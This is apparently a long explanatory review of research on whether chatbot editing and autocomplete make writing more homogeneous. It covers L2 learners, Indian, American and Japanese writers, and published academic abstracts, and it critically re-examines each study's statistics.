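|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.0090 | 0.0074 (−18%) | 0.0071 (−21%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0090 | 0.0071 (−21%) | 0.0070 (−22%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0090 | 0.0111 (+23%) | 0.0064 (−29%) |

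With the grammar instruction, two models made the abstracts more alike and Llama made them more varied. Llama's increase narrowly missed significance on the study's main test (p = 0.066), although the confidence interval for the change excluded zero. Across 2,348 student essays, a grammar instruction cut the variance by 41% with Gemini but left it practically unchanged with GPT-3.5. This instruction was again loosely worded, with a request for the best syntax and grammar "and other revisions that are necessary". Homogenisation is the usual result in these experiments, but it depends on the model and the text more than one would expect from the headline range.

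After ChatGPT's release, the averages of the complexity measures rose, while the differences between texts shrank. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, incorrectly says that growing use of chatbots reduced the complexity of language.

To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, Sourati and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each original and its rewrite. This score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts themselves and rated them 2.97 out of 3 for similarity, though none of those pairs were scientific.

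Part of the disagreement with Abdulhai and colleagues is about what counts as a large change. For embeddings of length one, a similarity of *s* corresponds to a distance *d* on the map, where

d² = 2(1 − s)

A similarity of 0.95 therefore gives a distance of about 0.32. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models moved essays by 0.23 to 0.35 when told to rewrite them at a similar length, and they consider shifts of this size large. The two studies used different embedding models, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the same rewrite could be judged faithful in one study and distorted in the other. A score of 0.95 is also hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated abstracts would score.

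The researchers also gave their models different tasks. Sourati and colleagues asked for rewording, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues gave the models experts' comments about content and, for some revisions, asked for new material. The models differed by a generation or more. The texts differed too, since a few words can change the stance of an opinion piece, while an abstract mostly reports what someone did. Sourati and colleagues tested seven collections of text, and the scientific abstracts were among those that kept their meaning best.

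Sourati and colleagues also tracked 80,238 real abstracts in computational linguistics and computer vision, posted between January 2018 and November 2024. The variance in complexity was already falling before ChatGPT's release. It did not drop suddenly at the release, but it then fell nearly three times as fast. Months with more apparently AI-written abstracts tended to precede further falls. This is consistent with chatbots being a cause, but also with other changes in who was publishing in these fields and how.

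### Other traces of the writer

Besides first language, writing can contain clues to a writer's age group, gender, politics and personality. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these traits from people's original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. Scores fell by about six points on average, on a 100-point scale. For speeches in the US Congress, the score for party dropped from 66 to 59, compared with 49 for guessing. The score for age group dropped from 35 to 26, barely above the 24 expected from guessing. The rewritten texts had fewer pronouns, swear words and conversational fillers such as "yeah".

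The classifiers' mistakes were also skewed after rewriting, with too many authors labelled as older, male and Democratic. Sourati and colleagues conclude that chatbots shift writing toward the style of such people. They may be right, but the Spanish and Chinese labels in the first-language experiment suggest another explanation. A classifier may default to one label when rewriting removes the features it relies on, and that default can differ between classifiers. Sourati and colleagues did find the same skew with all three rewriting models, but to show that the rewritten speeches resemble those of older Democratic men, they would need to compare the two directly.

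### When the writer can refuse

All of these editing experiments passed a text through a model once and kept the output. Uluslu and colleagues acknowledge that real writers reject edits, ask for smaller ones and put their own phrases back.

In a user study, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had to write without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of the 55, 28 generated little or none of their text with it, and some used it only to look things up or get advice. Their essays resembled those written without AI, both on the embedding map and in how the writers rated them.

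The other 27 relied heavily on the chatbot. Their essays took no side 69% more often than essays by the people without AI. They also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were just as satisfied with them.

Access to the chatbot was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write the essay, which would explain some of the difference. L2 writers may find it harder to tell needed corrections from optional ones, and so accept more of both, but the study could not test this because all its participants were native English speakers living in the United States.

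### Newer models and scientific prose

The experiments on first language and on meaning used short essays by learners and students, not research papers. Sourati and colleagues used scientific abstracts, but did not separate authors writing in their first language from those writing in a second. Developers have since replaced all the models that did the editing. Tests on somewhat newer models suggest that they still change too much, but none of these tests repeats the first-language experiment.

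The seven models that overcorrected in Karpo and Chernodub's study included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karpo and Chernodub also tried a stricter instruction to make minimal edits and not paraphrase. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, this raised precision from 45% to 56%, but recall, the share of the annotators' corrections that the model made, fell from 47% to 28%. Recall fell for every model, by between 6 and 22 percentage points. A writer who gives such an instruction should therefore expect more errors to remain in the text.

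Models of similar ability can differ a good deal in how much they change unnecessarily. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) studied program code, where it is easy to check whether a repair works, and found that one version of GPT-5.5 made over four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had language models edit computer-science abstracts and scored each abstract on 25 measures of clear writing, such as whether the subject of a sentence names who is acting. The models raised the weakest abstracts to about average and made the best ones worse, which would leave the set more alike. This may be partly statistical, because texts chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average after anyone changes them. Human editors in the same study also improved the weakest passages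 and damaged the strongest. The models were asked to improve the abstracts in general, so the result is only weak evidence of what they change when asked just to correct grammar.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that text edited by a model differs from human writing in different ways than text a model writes from scratch. They studied 273,420 edited versions of human texts, including scientific abstracts. Texts written from scratch used a more varied vocabulary than human texts and had higher entropy, meaning that their words were spread more evenly and were harder to predict. In edited texts, variety rose only slightly and entropy fell. A change in lexical density, the proportion of words that carry content, was the clearest sign of editing but hardly helped to identify text written from scratch.

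Some of the instructions in that study concerned grammar, but every instruction came with a target for how much of the text to change, and even the lowest target was 30%. The human annotators who corrected the learners' essays had needed only about 13 changes per 100 words.

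## What happens when Indian and American writers use the same suggestions?

In most of the editing experiments, a model rewrote a finished text and the author could not reject the changes. Autocomplete offers a few words at a time, which writers can accept or ignore. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested whether such suggestions still pull people from different countries toward one way of writing. Abdulhai and colleagues' user study could not test this because it recruited only native speakers in the United States. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in their respective countries their whole lives.

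Participants wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers chose these topics to bring out cultural differences, including less visible ones such as how to address a superior. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared in grey after the cursor, and participants could press Tab to accept them. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without suggestions.

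Writers were randomly assigned to receive suggestions or not, so the suggestions are the likely cause of any consistent difference between aided and unaided writers from the same country. But nationality was not randomly assigned, so if Indian and American writers responded differently, the reason could be their experience with English, their trust in AI or some other difference between them.

### Time saved and suggestions accepted

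| Average per task | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Time without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text from GPT-4o | 53% | 42% |
| Tasks with at least one accepted suggestion modified | 63.5% | 59.4% |

The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that Americans gained more, because Indians scored lower on a different measure, which divides writing speed in words per second by the number of suggestions accepted. But accepting more suggestions lowers this score even if speed stays the same. Someone who writes 0.3 words per second scores 0.1 with three accepted suggestions and 0.05 with six. The comparison included only texts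 with at most seven accepted suggestions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It seems safer to conclude that both groups saved about the same share of their time and that Indians used more of GPT-4o's words to do so.

The paper also reports that Indians had to modify suggestions in significantly more tasks, which would mean that the suggestions suited them less well. But the gap between the groups was four points, which could easily be chance, since each group's percentage varied by four to five points from one random resample of the tasks to the next. The researchers tested the gap by treating the percentages from 100 resamples as if they were fresh observations, and almost any gap would pass such a test with enough resamples.

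### More alike, and in which direction

To measure similarity, the researchers turned each text into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity between texts on the same topic. Suggestions made texts within each group more alike, by similar amounts for Indians and Americans. They also made the two groups' texts more like each other, with the average similarity between an Indian and an American text rising from 0.48 when both writers worked unaided to 0.54 when both had suggestions.

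Text length can distort this measure. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same Reddit comments to different lengths and found that the longer versions looked more alike with two of three embedding models. Length is unlikely to explain the result here, because the texts were about equally long in all four groups. However, the reported p-values are too small, because the tests treated every comparison as independent. The 2,784 comparisons between unaided texts came from only 53 people, so each text appeared in dozens of comparisons.

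Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so if Indian and American texts become more alike, the score can't show which group changed. The researchers therefore compared texts by Indians who had suggestions with texts by Americans who did not, and then the reverse. Compared with when neither group had suggestions, similarity was 0.22 standard deviations higher when only the Indians had them and 0.12 higher when only the Americans did. This is evidence that the suggestions moved Indians' writing toward Americans' unaided writing, in addition to homogenising the writing of both groups.

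Both shifts are small, though, and the paper does not test whether 0.22 differs reliably from 0.12. The Indian writers also took a larger share of their words from GPT-4o. If the shift grew in proportion to that share, heavier use would explain about a third of the gap.

Vocabulary measurements support the same conclusion. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Without suggestions, Indian writers had a lower ratio than American writers. With suggestions, the Indians' ratio rose to about the American level while the Americans' did not change, so it was clearly the Indian writers who moved on this measure. However, many writing teachers would welcome a more varied vocabulary.

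### Telling the two groups apart

If suggestions remove differences between Indian and American writing, a classifier should identify a writer's country less accurately when the writer has used them. The researchers trained one classifier on embeddings of the unaided texts and another on embeddings of the aided texts, then tested each on texts left out of its training. Accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them, so the writer's country was still usually identifiable even when GPT-4o had supplied about half the words.

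Much of that success could come from subject matter, since an essay on Diwali is probably by an Indian whatever its style. The emails avoid most of this problem, and the classifier's accuracy on them fell much more, from 82.9% to 60.0%. The suggestions had removed nearly everything the classifier could use, since a program that always answered "Indian" would have scored 55% (Indians wrote 36 of the 65 aided emails).

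The researchers take this as a change in how people write, not only in what they write about. However, the emails also differed in content, because each writer had to give a reason for the leave. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same email task and model, found that most writers who had AI help gave a vague reason such as a "family emergency", and only 16% gave a specific one. If people are more specific when they write without AI, its suggestions could remove clues about their lives, as well as their style, that a classifier would otherwise use.

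Grammar correction by GPT-4o probably wasn't the main reason the two groups' writing converged. Agarwal and colleagues ran LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, on all the texts, with its spelling rules turned off so that it wouldn't count Indian names as errors. Errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the fall was statistically significant only for the Americans. If grammar correction had caused the convergence, the Indians' errors should have fallen more than the Americans'.

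### Diwali, biryani and favourite celebrities

One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but also used phrases that would fit Christmas equally well, calling the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations" filled with "happiness and warmth".

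The essays on biryani, a spiced rice dish, show a similar contrast. A writer without suggestions described biryani in the style of Malabar, a region on India's south-western coast, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. A writer with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices" and the way it melts in the mouth. The researchers argue that such phrases present Indian food as exotic, the way an outsider might.

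The two essays in each pair are by different people, not before-and-after versions of one text, and the paper gives no count of how often each kind of detail appeared. Its examples also include exceptions. An aided essay on Ugadi, the new year festival in several southern Indian states, explains how the family offers a special dish to its deities before sharing it, while the unaided essay gives less detail about the ritual.

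GPT-4o's first suggestions were heavily Western. It always suggested pizza or sushi first for food, and Christmas first for festivals. Three Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, and none without them did. The share of Indians who chose Christmas hardly differed, at 3 of 24 without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them.

The paper reports that the share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% without suggestions to 44% with them. But the full list in its appendix shows that 23 of the 36 Indians who had suggestions, or 64%, chose an Indian. The 44% is based on a count of 16, which is the number of different Indian names, and several people picked the same ones, such as the actor Shah Rukh Khan. So the suggestions did not visibly turn Indians away from Indian celebrities, even though GPT-4o's first suggestion was almost always a Western one.

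These writing tasks are quite different from academic publishing. Autocomplete has more opportunity than a grammar corrector to change content, because it suggests what to say next rather than correcting what the writer has already said. A methods section also has less room for family customs than an essay about a festival. Of the four tasks, the emails are closest to academic prose because they also follow fairly fixed conventions. The classifier's accuracy fell further on the emails than on all four tasks combined.

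### Later experiments in India and the United States

Gao and colleagues gave similar tasks to 149 new participants, again with GPT-4o. The Indians again took more of their text from suggestions, 44% against 18% for the Americans. Both groups modified a similar share of the suggestions, 8% and 6%, which is another reason to doubt that Indians had more correcting to do. Everyone had suggestions this time, so the study could not show again whether suggestions make writing more alike.

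The study tested whether a warning helps. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of values attributed to the AI, such as the importance of religion or family. Participants who saw no chart took 36% of their text from suggestions. Those who saw the chart before doing anything else took 24%, and their essays were less alike. When participants answered questions about their own values before seeing the chart, it had no clear effect on how much they relied on the AI, and their essays were no more varied.

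Writers may need such a warning because they don't notice the influence. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written with AI suggestions and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions became central to the work and displaced some of the writers' own thinking about what to say. The writers still felt fully in control because they could, in principle, edit anything.

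Another possible remedy is a model built in the writer's own country. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 115 Indian participants and Sarvam-M, which an Indian company made by further training a model from the French company Mistral. The table shows the average similarity between the aided texts and texts that Indians wrote unaided.

| Source of suggestions | Similarity to unaided Indian writing |
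|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.559 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.575 |
| Sarvam-M, told that the user is Indian | 0.578 |

Sarvam-M, an Indian model, barely helped. For foods and public figures, 92% of its first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, it suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it kept producing phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

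The unaided and GPT-4o groups in *Fluent but Foreign* are the same sizes as the Indian groups in the original experiment, 24 and 36, so they are probably the same people and not an independent replication. If so, the two papers' results can be compared. The original results imply a similarity of roughly 0.51 between aided Indian texts and unaided American ones, while the table gives 0.56 between aided and unaided Indian texts. GPT-4o had moved the Indians' writing toward American writing, but it was still more similar to unaided Indian writing than to unaided American writing.

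### Japanese and American emails

An experiment with newer models, and with Japanese rather than Indian writers, found that the influence can run in either direction. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language: one unaided, one from a direct draft and one from a draft full of apologies and polite hedges. The researchers picked the most contrasting pairs of drafts from candidates produced by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

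The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Without help, Japanese writers used more of them than American writers did. The direct draft moved Japanese writers 3.7 markers away from their own style, and the apologetic draft moved American writers 4.9 markers away from theirs. Drafts that matched the writer's culture moved each group by about half a marker or less.

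Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's culture, but simple copying would give the same result. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so people ended up close to the draft, and those who had started further away moved further. The study's statistical model supports this explanation. Among people given the same kind of draft, someone whose unaided email had ten more markers than another person's would be expected to have less than one more in the final version.

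Because the researchers selected drafts for contrast, these shifts do not show which style the models usually produce. Across all 54 candidate drafts, those from Japanese prompts averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words, and those from English prompts averaged 7.8. The models' style evidently varied with the prompt's language, so a Japanese author who asks for help in English may get a more direct style than the same model would have used in Japanese.

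## Has published academic English become more alike?

In experiments, chatbots made drafts more alike, and their suggestions made Indian writing more like American writing. These effects may not carry over to published papers, because coauthors rewrite drafts, reviewers object to them, copyeditors correct them, and authors may reject most of what a chatbot suggests. Several teams have therefore studied published papers directly, in collections ranging from about a thousand to several million.

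### How many papers show signs of AI

AI could hardly have changed academic English as a whole if few authors used it. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated AI use from word counts in 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They took 379 words that had become unusually common since ChatGPT's release, such as "delves" and "potential". They fitted a straight line to the frequency of these words from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to predict how often authors would have used them without AI.

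In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the earlier trend predicted 33%. A chatbot can raise this share only by adding "these" to abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. So if *q* is the observed share and *p* the predicted one, the share of AI-assisted abstracts is at least

(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%

Searching for many of these words at once raises the minimum estimate of AI use, because an AI-assisted abstract that lacks one of them probably contains another. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI in December 2025. These figures also include papers by people who picked up chatbot vocabulary but wrote without AI, because the estimate is based on the assumption that people's own word choices would have stayed on the old trend.

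AI use differs greatly between countries. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that, across 2025, AI was used in 85% of papers from South Korea, 82% from China and 28% from the United Kingdom. The average was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest of the world.

*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists...* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in biomedical papers up to 2024. The estimated share of AI-generated sentences, rather than papers, rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking ones. The starting figures predate ChatGPT and are probably mostly false positives, so the rises are more informative than the levels. The rise tended to be larger where adults' English was weaker. From 2021–2022 to 2023–2024, the share grew by 10.2 percentage points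 in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands.

Estimates outside biomedicine are lower. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that AI influenced 15.3% of abstracts in that field in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. Part of the difference comes from the method, which measures only the increase in how often marker words appear. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that this underestimates the share. Earlier studies using similar methods estimated 12% to 16% for biomedical and general research papers in 2024, while the method Holzwarth and colleagues used gives 31% for biomedical abstracts.

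Some of the variation is between disciplines. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (Cong and Zhu, 2025) studied 627,000 abstracts from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. Cong and Zhu had GPT-3.5 revise older abstracts and trained classifiers to tell the revisions from the originals. By the end of 2023, the classifiers attributed 22% of computer-science abstracts to GPT but only 3.5% of mathematics abstracts. The figure was nearly 25% for authors with East Asian names.

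Cong and Zhu also report that authors increasingly asked for more than grammar correction. Over 2023, the share of GPT-revised abstracts that a classifier labelled as grammar corrections fell from 22% to 9.7%, while the share labelled as comprehensive revisions rose from 19.5% to 27.7%. The grammar-correction figures are weak because the classifier recognised only 18% of grammar corrections.

### A small shift toward US papers

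Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) tested for convergence directly in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* They studied 5.65 million papers from 2021 to 2024 in Scopus, a large database of journal articles. Each paper had at least one author at an institution in a non-English-speaking country.

To identify AI-assisted papers, the researchers started with 65 words and word stems that others had linked to chatbots, including "delve", "pivotal" and "underscore". Within each field, they kept only the words whose frequency had at least quadrupled between 2021 and 2024. They flagged a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained at least one of these words.

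They measured similarity using SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, which turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. They compared each embedding with those of every paper from the same field and year whose authors all worked in the United States, and averaged the cosine similarities. The typical paper scored 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

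Flagged papers might resemble US papers for reasons unrelated to AI, so simply comparing them with unflagged papers would be weak evidence of AI's effect. A difference-in-differences design tests whether the gap between the two groups changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much closer flagged papers were to US papers | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
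| Change since 2022 | | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The gap was the same in 2021 and 2022, then widened. The statistical model compares papers in the same journal and year, so a change that affects a whole journal equally, such as a new copyeditor, can't produce this result.

Filimonovic and colleagues describe the changes as 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. These figures appear to be hundredths of a point on the similarity scale, because the regression table in their appendix lists 0.002 and 0.004. The 2024 change is about 0.5% of the average score.

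The standard deviation of scores across papers is 0.03, so the difference of 0.004 is about an eighth of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile. The difference is slightly larger than the 0.003 associated with having a coauthor at an institution in an English-speaking country. It is statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with 14 million observations.

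The true effect of AI could be larger, because many AI-assisted papers probably went unflagged and were counted in the comparison group, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups. Only about 6% of the observations were flagged. Even if all of them dated from 2024, they would make up just 22% of that year's observations, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 31% of biomedical abstracts that year were AI-assisted.

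By 2024, the shift was largest in engineering and technology (0.005) and smallest in the social sciences (0.002). It was larger for teams from a single country (0.005) than for international teams (0.003). Among single-country teams, it was a little larger for those from countries whose national language is distant from English. This is roughly what one would expect if teams were using AI for work that an English-speaking colleague might otherwise do. Filimonovic and colleagues also report a larger shift in lower-impact journals, but the shift in their table is 0.004 for both lower- and higher-impact journals, so the difference is less than 0.001.

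When the researchers flagged only papers with at least two of the marker words and excluded those with just one, the shift was smaller and appeared only in 2024. If AI caused the shift, this stricter test should have shown a larger one, because papers with two marker words should be more reliably AI-assisted than papers with one.

### Toward US English, or toward the middle?

The flag and the similarity score both depend on the words in the abstract. Flagged papers were already 0.004 closer to US papers in 2022, when almost none of their authors could have used ChatGPT, and that gap is as large as the whole increase since then. One likely reason is that authors in English-speaking countries already favoured many of these words. Holzwarth and colleagues found that, before 2023, their own marker words were much more common in papers from those countries. Adding "underscore" to an abstract may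 therefore both trigger the flag and raise the score slightly, without making the rest of the prose more American.

Embeddings also reflect subject matter. In the life sciences, average similarity to US papers fell in 2023. Filimonovic and colleagues attribute this to the decline of research on COVID-19, a subject researchers everywhere had been writing about. Comparing papers within one journal and year removes much of this problem, but articles in the same journal still differ in topic. A materials scientist who applies machine learning may be more likely than a colleague both to use a chatbot and to share a topic with US authors.

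Filimonovic and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other benchmarks: US papers without the marker words, US papers from 2021, and US papers in the top 10% of journals. The shift appeared each time and was largest with the top journals. The first two checks make it unlikely that US authors' own use of AI explains the result. However, all three benchmarks are American, so none can show that the papers moved toward US English rather than toward scientific English in general.

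The way the score works makes this a real concern. If *u* is a paper's embedding, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the embeddings of the US papers, and all have length one, then the average cosine similarity is

(*u*·*v*₁ + … + *u*·*v*ₙ) / *n* = *u*·*v̄*

where *v̄* is the average of the US embeddings. A paper therefore scores higher by moving toward the centre of the US papers. The centres of the British, German and Chinese papers in the same field probably lie close by, so a chatbot that made every abstract more typical of its field would raise the US score without favouring American usage. Measuring similarity to British papers, or to papers from non-English-speaking countries in 2021, would help to separate the two explanations. If those scores rose just as much, the papers would have become more alike without any special pull toward the United States.

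Findings by Holzwarth and colleagues suggest that L1 and L2 authors' papers have moved closer together, but don't settle which standard they are moving toward. Papers from non-English-speaking countries now use the marker words almost as often as papers from English-speaking countries, but both groups use them more than native speakers did before ChatGPT.

Cong and Zhu found that the words native and non-native authors use in their abstracts became more similar after ChatGPT's release, but only in abstracts that the classifiers attributed to GPT. Some of this similarity comes from the method, because the classifiers select abstracts that read like GPT's revisions. Cong and Zhu also warn that people who choose to use GPT differ from those who don't. For instance, junior researchers who used GPT still wrote less like senior researchers than other junior researchers did.

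### Is it harder to guess an author's first language?

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) applied native language identification to 1,200 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, a collection of computational linguistics papers. This test, which Uluslu and colleagues ran on learners' essays, requires neither a keyword flag nor a US benchmark.

The study compared abstracts from three periods: up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025. The first boundary marks Google's adoption of neural machine translation, which uses neural networks and produces more fluent sentences than earlier translation programs. The second marks the release of GPT-4. For each period, the study used 50 abstracts from each of eight groups: speakers of American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These labels were inferred from the authors' names and institutions.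 Two language models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, were then trained on other abstracts to identify the groups, a task in which guessing would be right one time in eight.

Qwen3's accuracy on 400 abstracts per period fell from 0.728 in the first period to 0.650 in the second and 0.633 in the third. Gemma 3's fell from 0.718 to 0.628 and then to 0.590. However, Gemma 3's results for the individual groups average 0.615 in the last period, and with groups of equal size the two figures should match. For both models, only the first fall was statistically significant.

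Utami and Sasano conclude that the largest change came with machine translation, not chatbots, but their samples are too small to establish this. With 400 abstracts per period, a fall of less than about seven points would usually not be statistically significant, so a moderate effect of chatbots could have gone undetected. Qwen3's first fall was six points larger than its second, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

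The groups also differ a good deal. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's abstracts that the classifier identified with how often it was right when it named that group.

| Group | Qwen3: to 2015, 2016–22, 2023–25 | Gemma 3: to 2015, 2016–22, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| British | 0.60, 0.44, 0.41 | 0.57, 0.44, 0.24 |
| Japanese | 0.76, 0.55, 0.46 | 0.76, 0.62, 0.51 |
| Korean | 0.78, 0.66, 0.63 | 0.76, 0.65, 0.59 |
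| Chinese | 0.88, 0.82, 0.87 | 0.81, 0.74, 0.89 |

The classifiers increasingly mislabeled the British authors' abstracts as American. These authors are native speakers, so AI removing learners' mistakes doesn't easily explain the change. AI tools replacing British usage with American usage could explain it, and that would be convergence toward one native-speaker norm at the expense of another. But most of the decline in Qwen3's accuracy on these abstracts came before 2023. It correctly identified 28 of the 50 in the first period, 16 in the second and 14 in the third.

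Of the 50 abstracts by Japanese authors in each period, Qwen3 identified 36, then 21, then 15. Utami and Sasano suspect that writing tools now correct the word order and sentence patterns that Japanese speakers carry over into English. In the last period, Qwen3 identified 49 of the 50 Korean abstracts, more than before, but the Korean scores fell because the model also labelled more than 50 abstracts by other people as Korean.

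Chinese authors remained easy to identify. Utami and Sasano have no data on which tools these authors used, but suggest that many use Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which may edit English differently. If they are right, AI could make writing more alike within China while keeping it distinct from writing elsewhere.

Subject matter could explain some of these results. The classifiers used full titles and abstracts, and computational linguists often study their own language. An abstract on splitting Japanese sentences into words is probably by a Japanese author, however good its English. If Japanese researchers have since moved to the same English-language tasks as everyone else, their abstracts would be harder to identify even if their style had not changed. Utami and Sasano acknowledge that topics shifted between the periods.

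### Rewriting the old abstracts

To separate style from topic, Utami and Sasano had language models rewrite the abstracts from all three periods, then ran the classifiers again. They used three instructions: to proofread the abstract; to fix its grammar, spelling and phrasing; and to rewrite it to the standard of a high-quality publication.

When GPT-4o rewrote the pre-2016 abstracts, Qwen3's F1 score for identifying the writers' first languages fell from 0.73 to 0.46, averaged across the three instructions. Qwen3 scored 0.62 on unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, so a single GPT-4o rewrite reduced the score by more than the difference between the two periods. Rewriting with Gemma 3 instead lowered it to 0.37. These averages don't separate the effect of proofreading from that of the other two instructions.

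Utami and Sasano interpret the results as a move toward American English. Qwen3 recognised 56% of the British abstracts in the oldest set, and 11% after GPT-4o rewrote them. But their precision and recall figures also show roughly how often Qwen3 chose each label, since each group wrote 50 of the 400 abstracts in a period.

| Label chosen by Qwen3 | To 2015: original | To 2015: rewritten | 2023–25: original | 2023–25: rewritten |
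|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 58 | 114 | 85 | 97 |
| British | 43 | 19 | 19 | 5 |
| Korean | 47 | 86 | 106 | 168 |

Rewriting made the labels "American" and "Korean" both almost twice as common for the oldest abstracts. For the newest, it added about 62 Korean labels and only 12 American ones. GPT-4o is unlikely to make English more Korean, so Qwen3 probably defaults to "Korean" when rewriting removes its usual clues, much as GPT-4o defaulted to "Spanish" for paraphrased learners' essays. The American label may partly be a default too. The rewriting test is therefore good evidence of homogenisation but much weaker evidence of convergence on American English.

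Utami and Sasano also measured grammatical features of the original abstracts. Before 2016, French, German and Italian authors used "a", "an" and "the" more often than East Asian authors did. In the latest period, their usage dropped toward the East Asian level. If authors were moving toward native usage, one would expect East Asian authors to use these words more. Utami and Sasano suggest that authors are moving toward the style that language models tend to produce. On other features, however, the groups moved closer to American English.

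### More varied words, more standard papers

Full papers give a different picture from abstracts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 in the main proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. It treats the 2024 conference as the first whose papers could have been written with help from widely available chatbots, because they were submitted in September 2023.

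In writing at CHI, a standard measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. Sentence lengths varied as much as before, although people often describe AI prose as monotonous. Kosch and colleagues conclude that CHI writing did not become more alike, and they say this challenges Sourati and colleagues' finding that chatbots reduce linguistic diversity.

However, both measures describe variety within a paper, while homogenisation means that differences between papers shrink. If every author replaced "show" with the same mixture of "underscore", "highlight" and "illuminate", each paper would have a richer vocabulary but the papers would be more alike.

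Kosch and colleagues made one comparison between papers, counting the four-word phrases that appeared in more than one. They drew 25 papers from each year, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and repeated this 60 times. From 2009 to 2020, an average of 0.39% of distinct phrases appeared in at least two of the papers. In each year from 2021 to 2025, the figure was between 0.42% and 0.45%, and in 2026 it returned to 0.39%. So papers shared slightly more phrasing for a while, but the rise began before ChatGPT's release and ended when AI use should have been at its highest.

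The conference also dropped its page limits in 2021, and the number of papers more than doubled between 2021 and 2026, which brought in many new authors. Even so, writing style clearly changed. Given one paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, a classifier using only function words such as "of", "this" and "while" would rank the newer one as more recent about 86% of the time. When Kosch and colleagues ran the same test on papers from either side of 2014, the figure was 58%, not far above chance.

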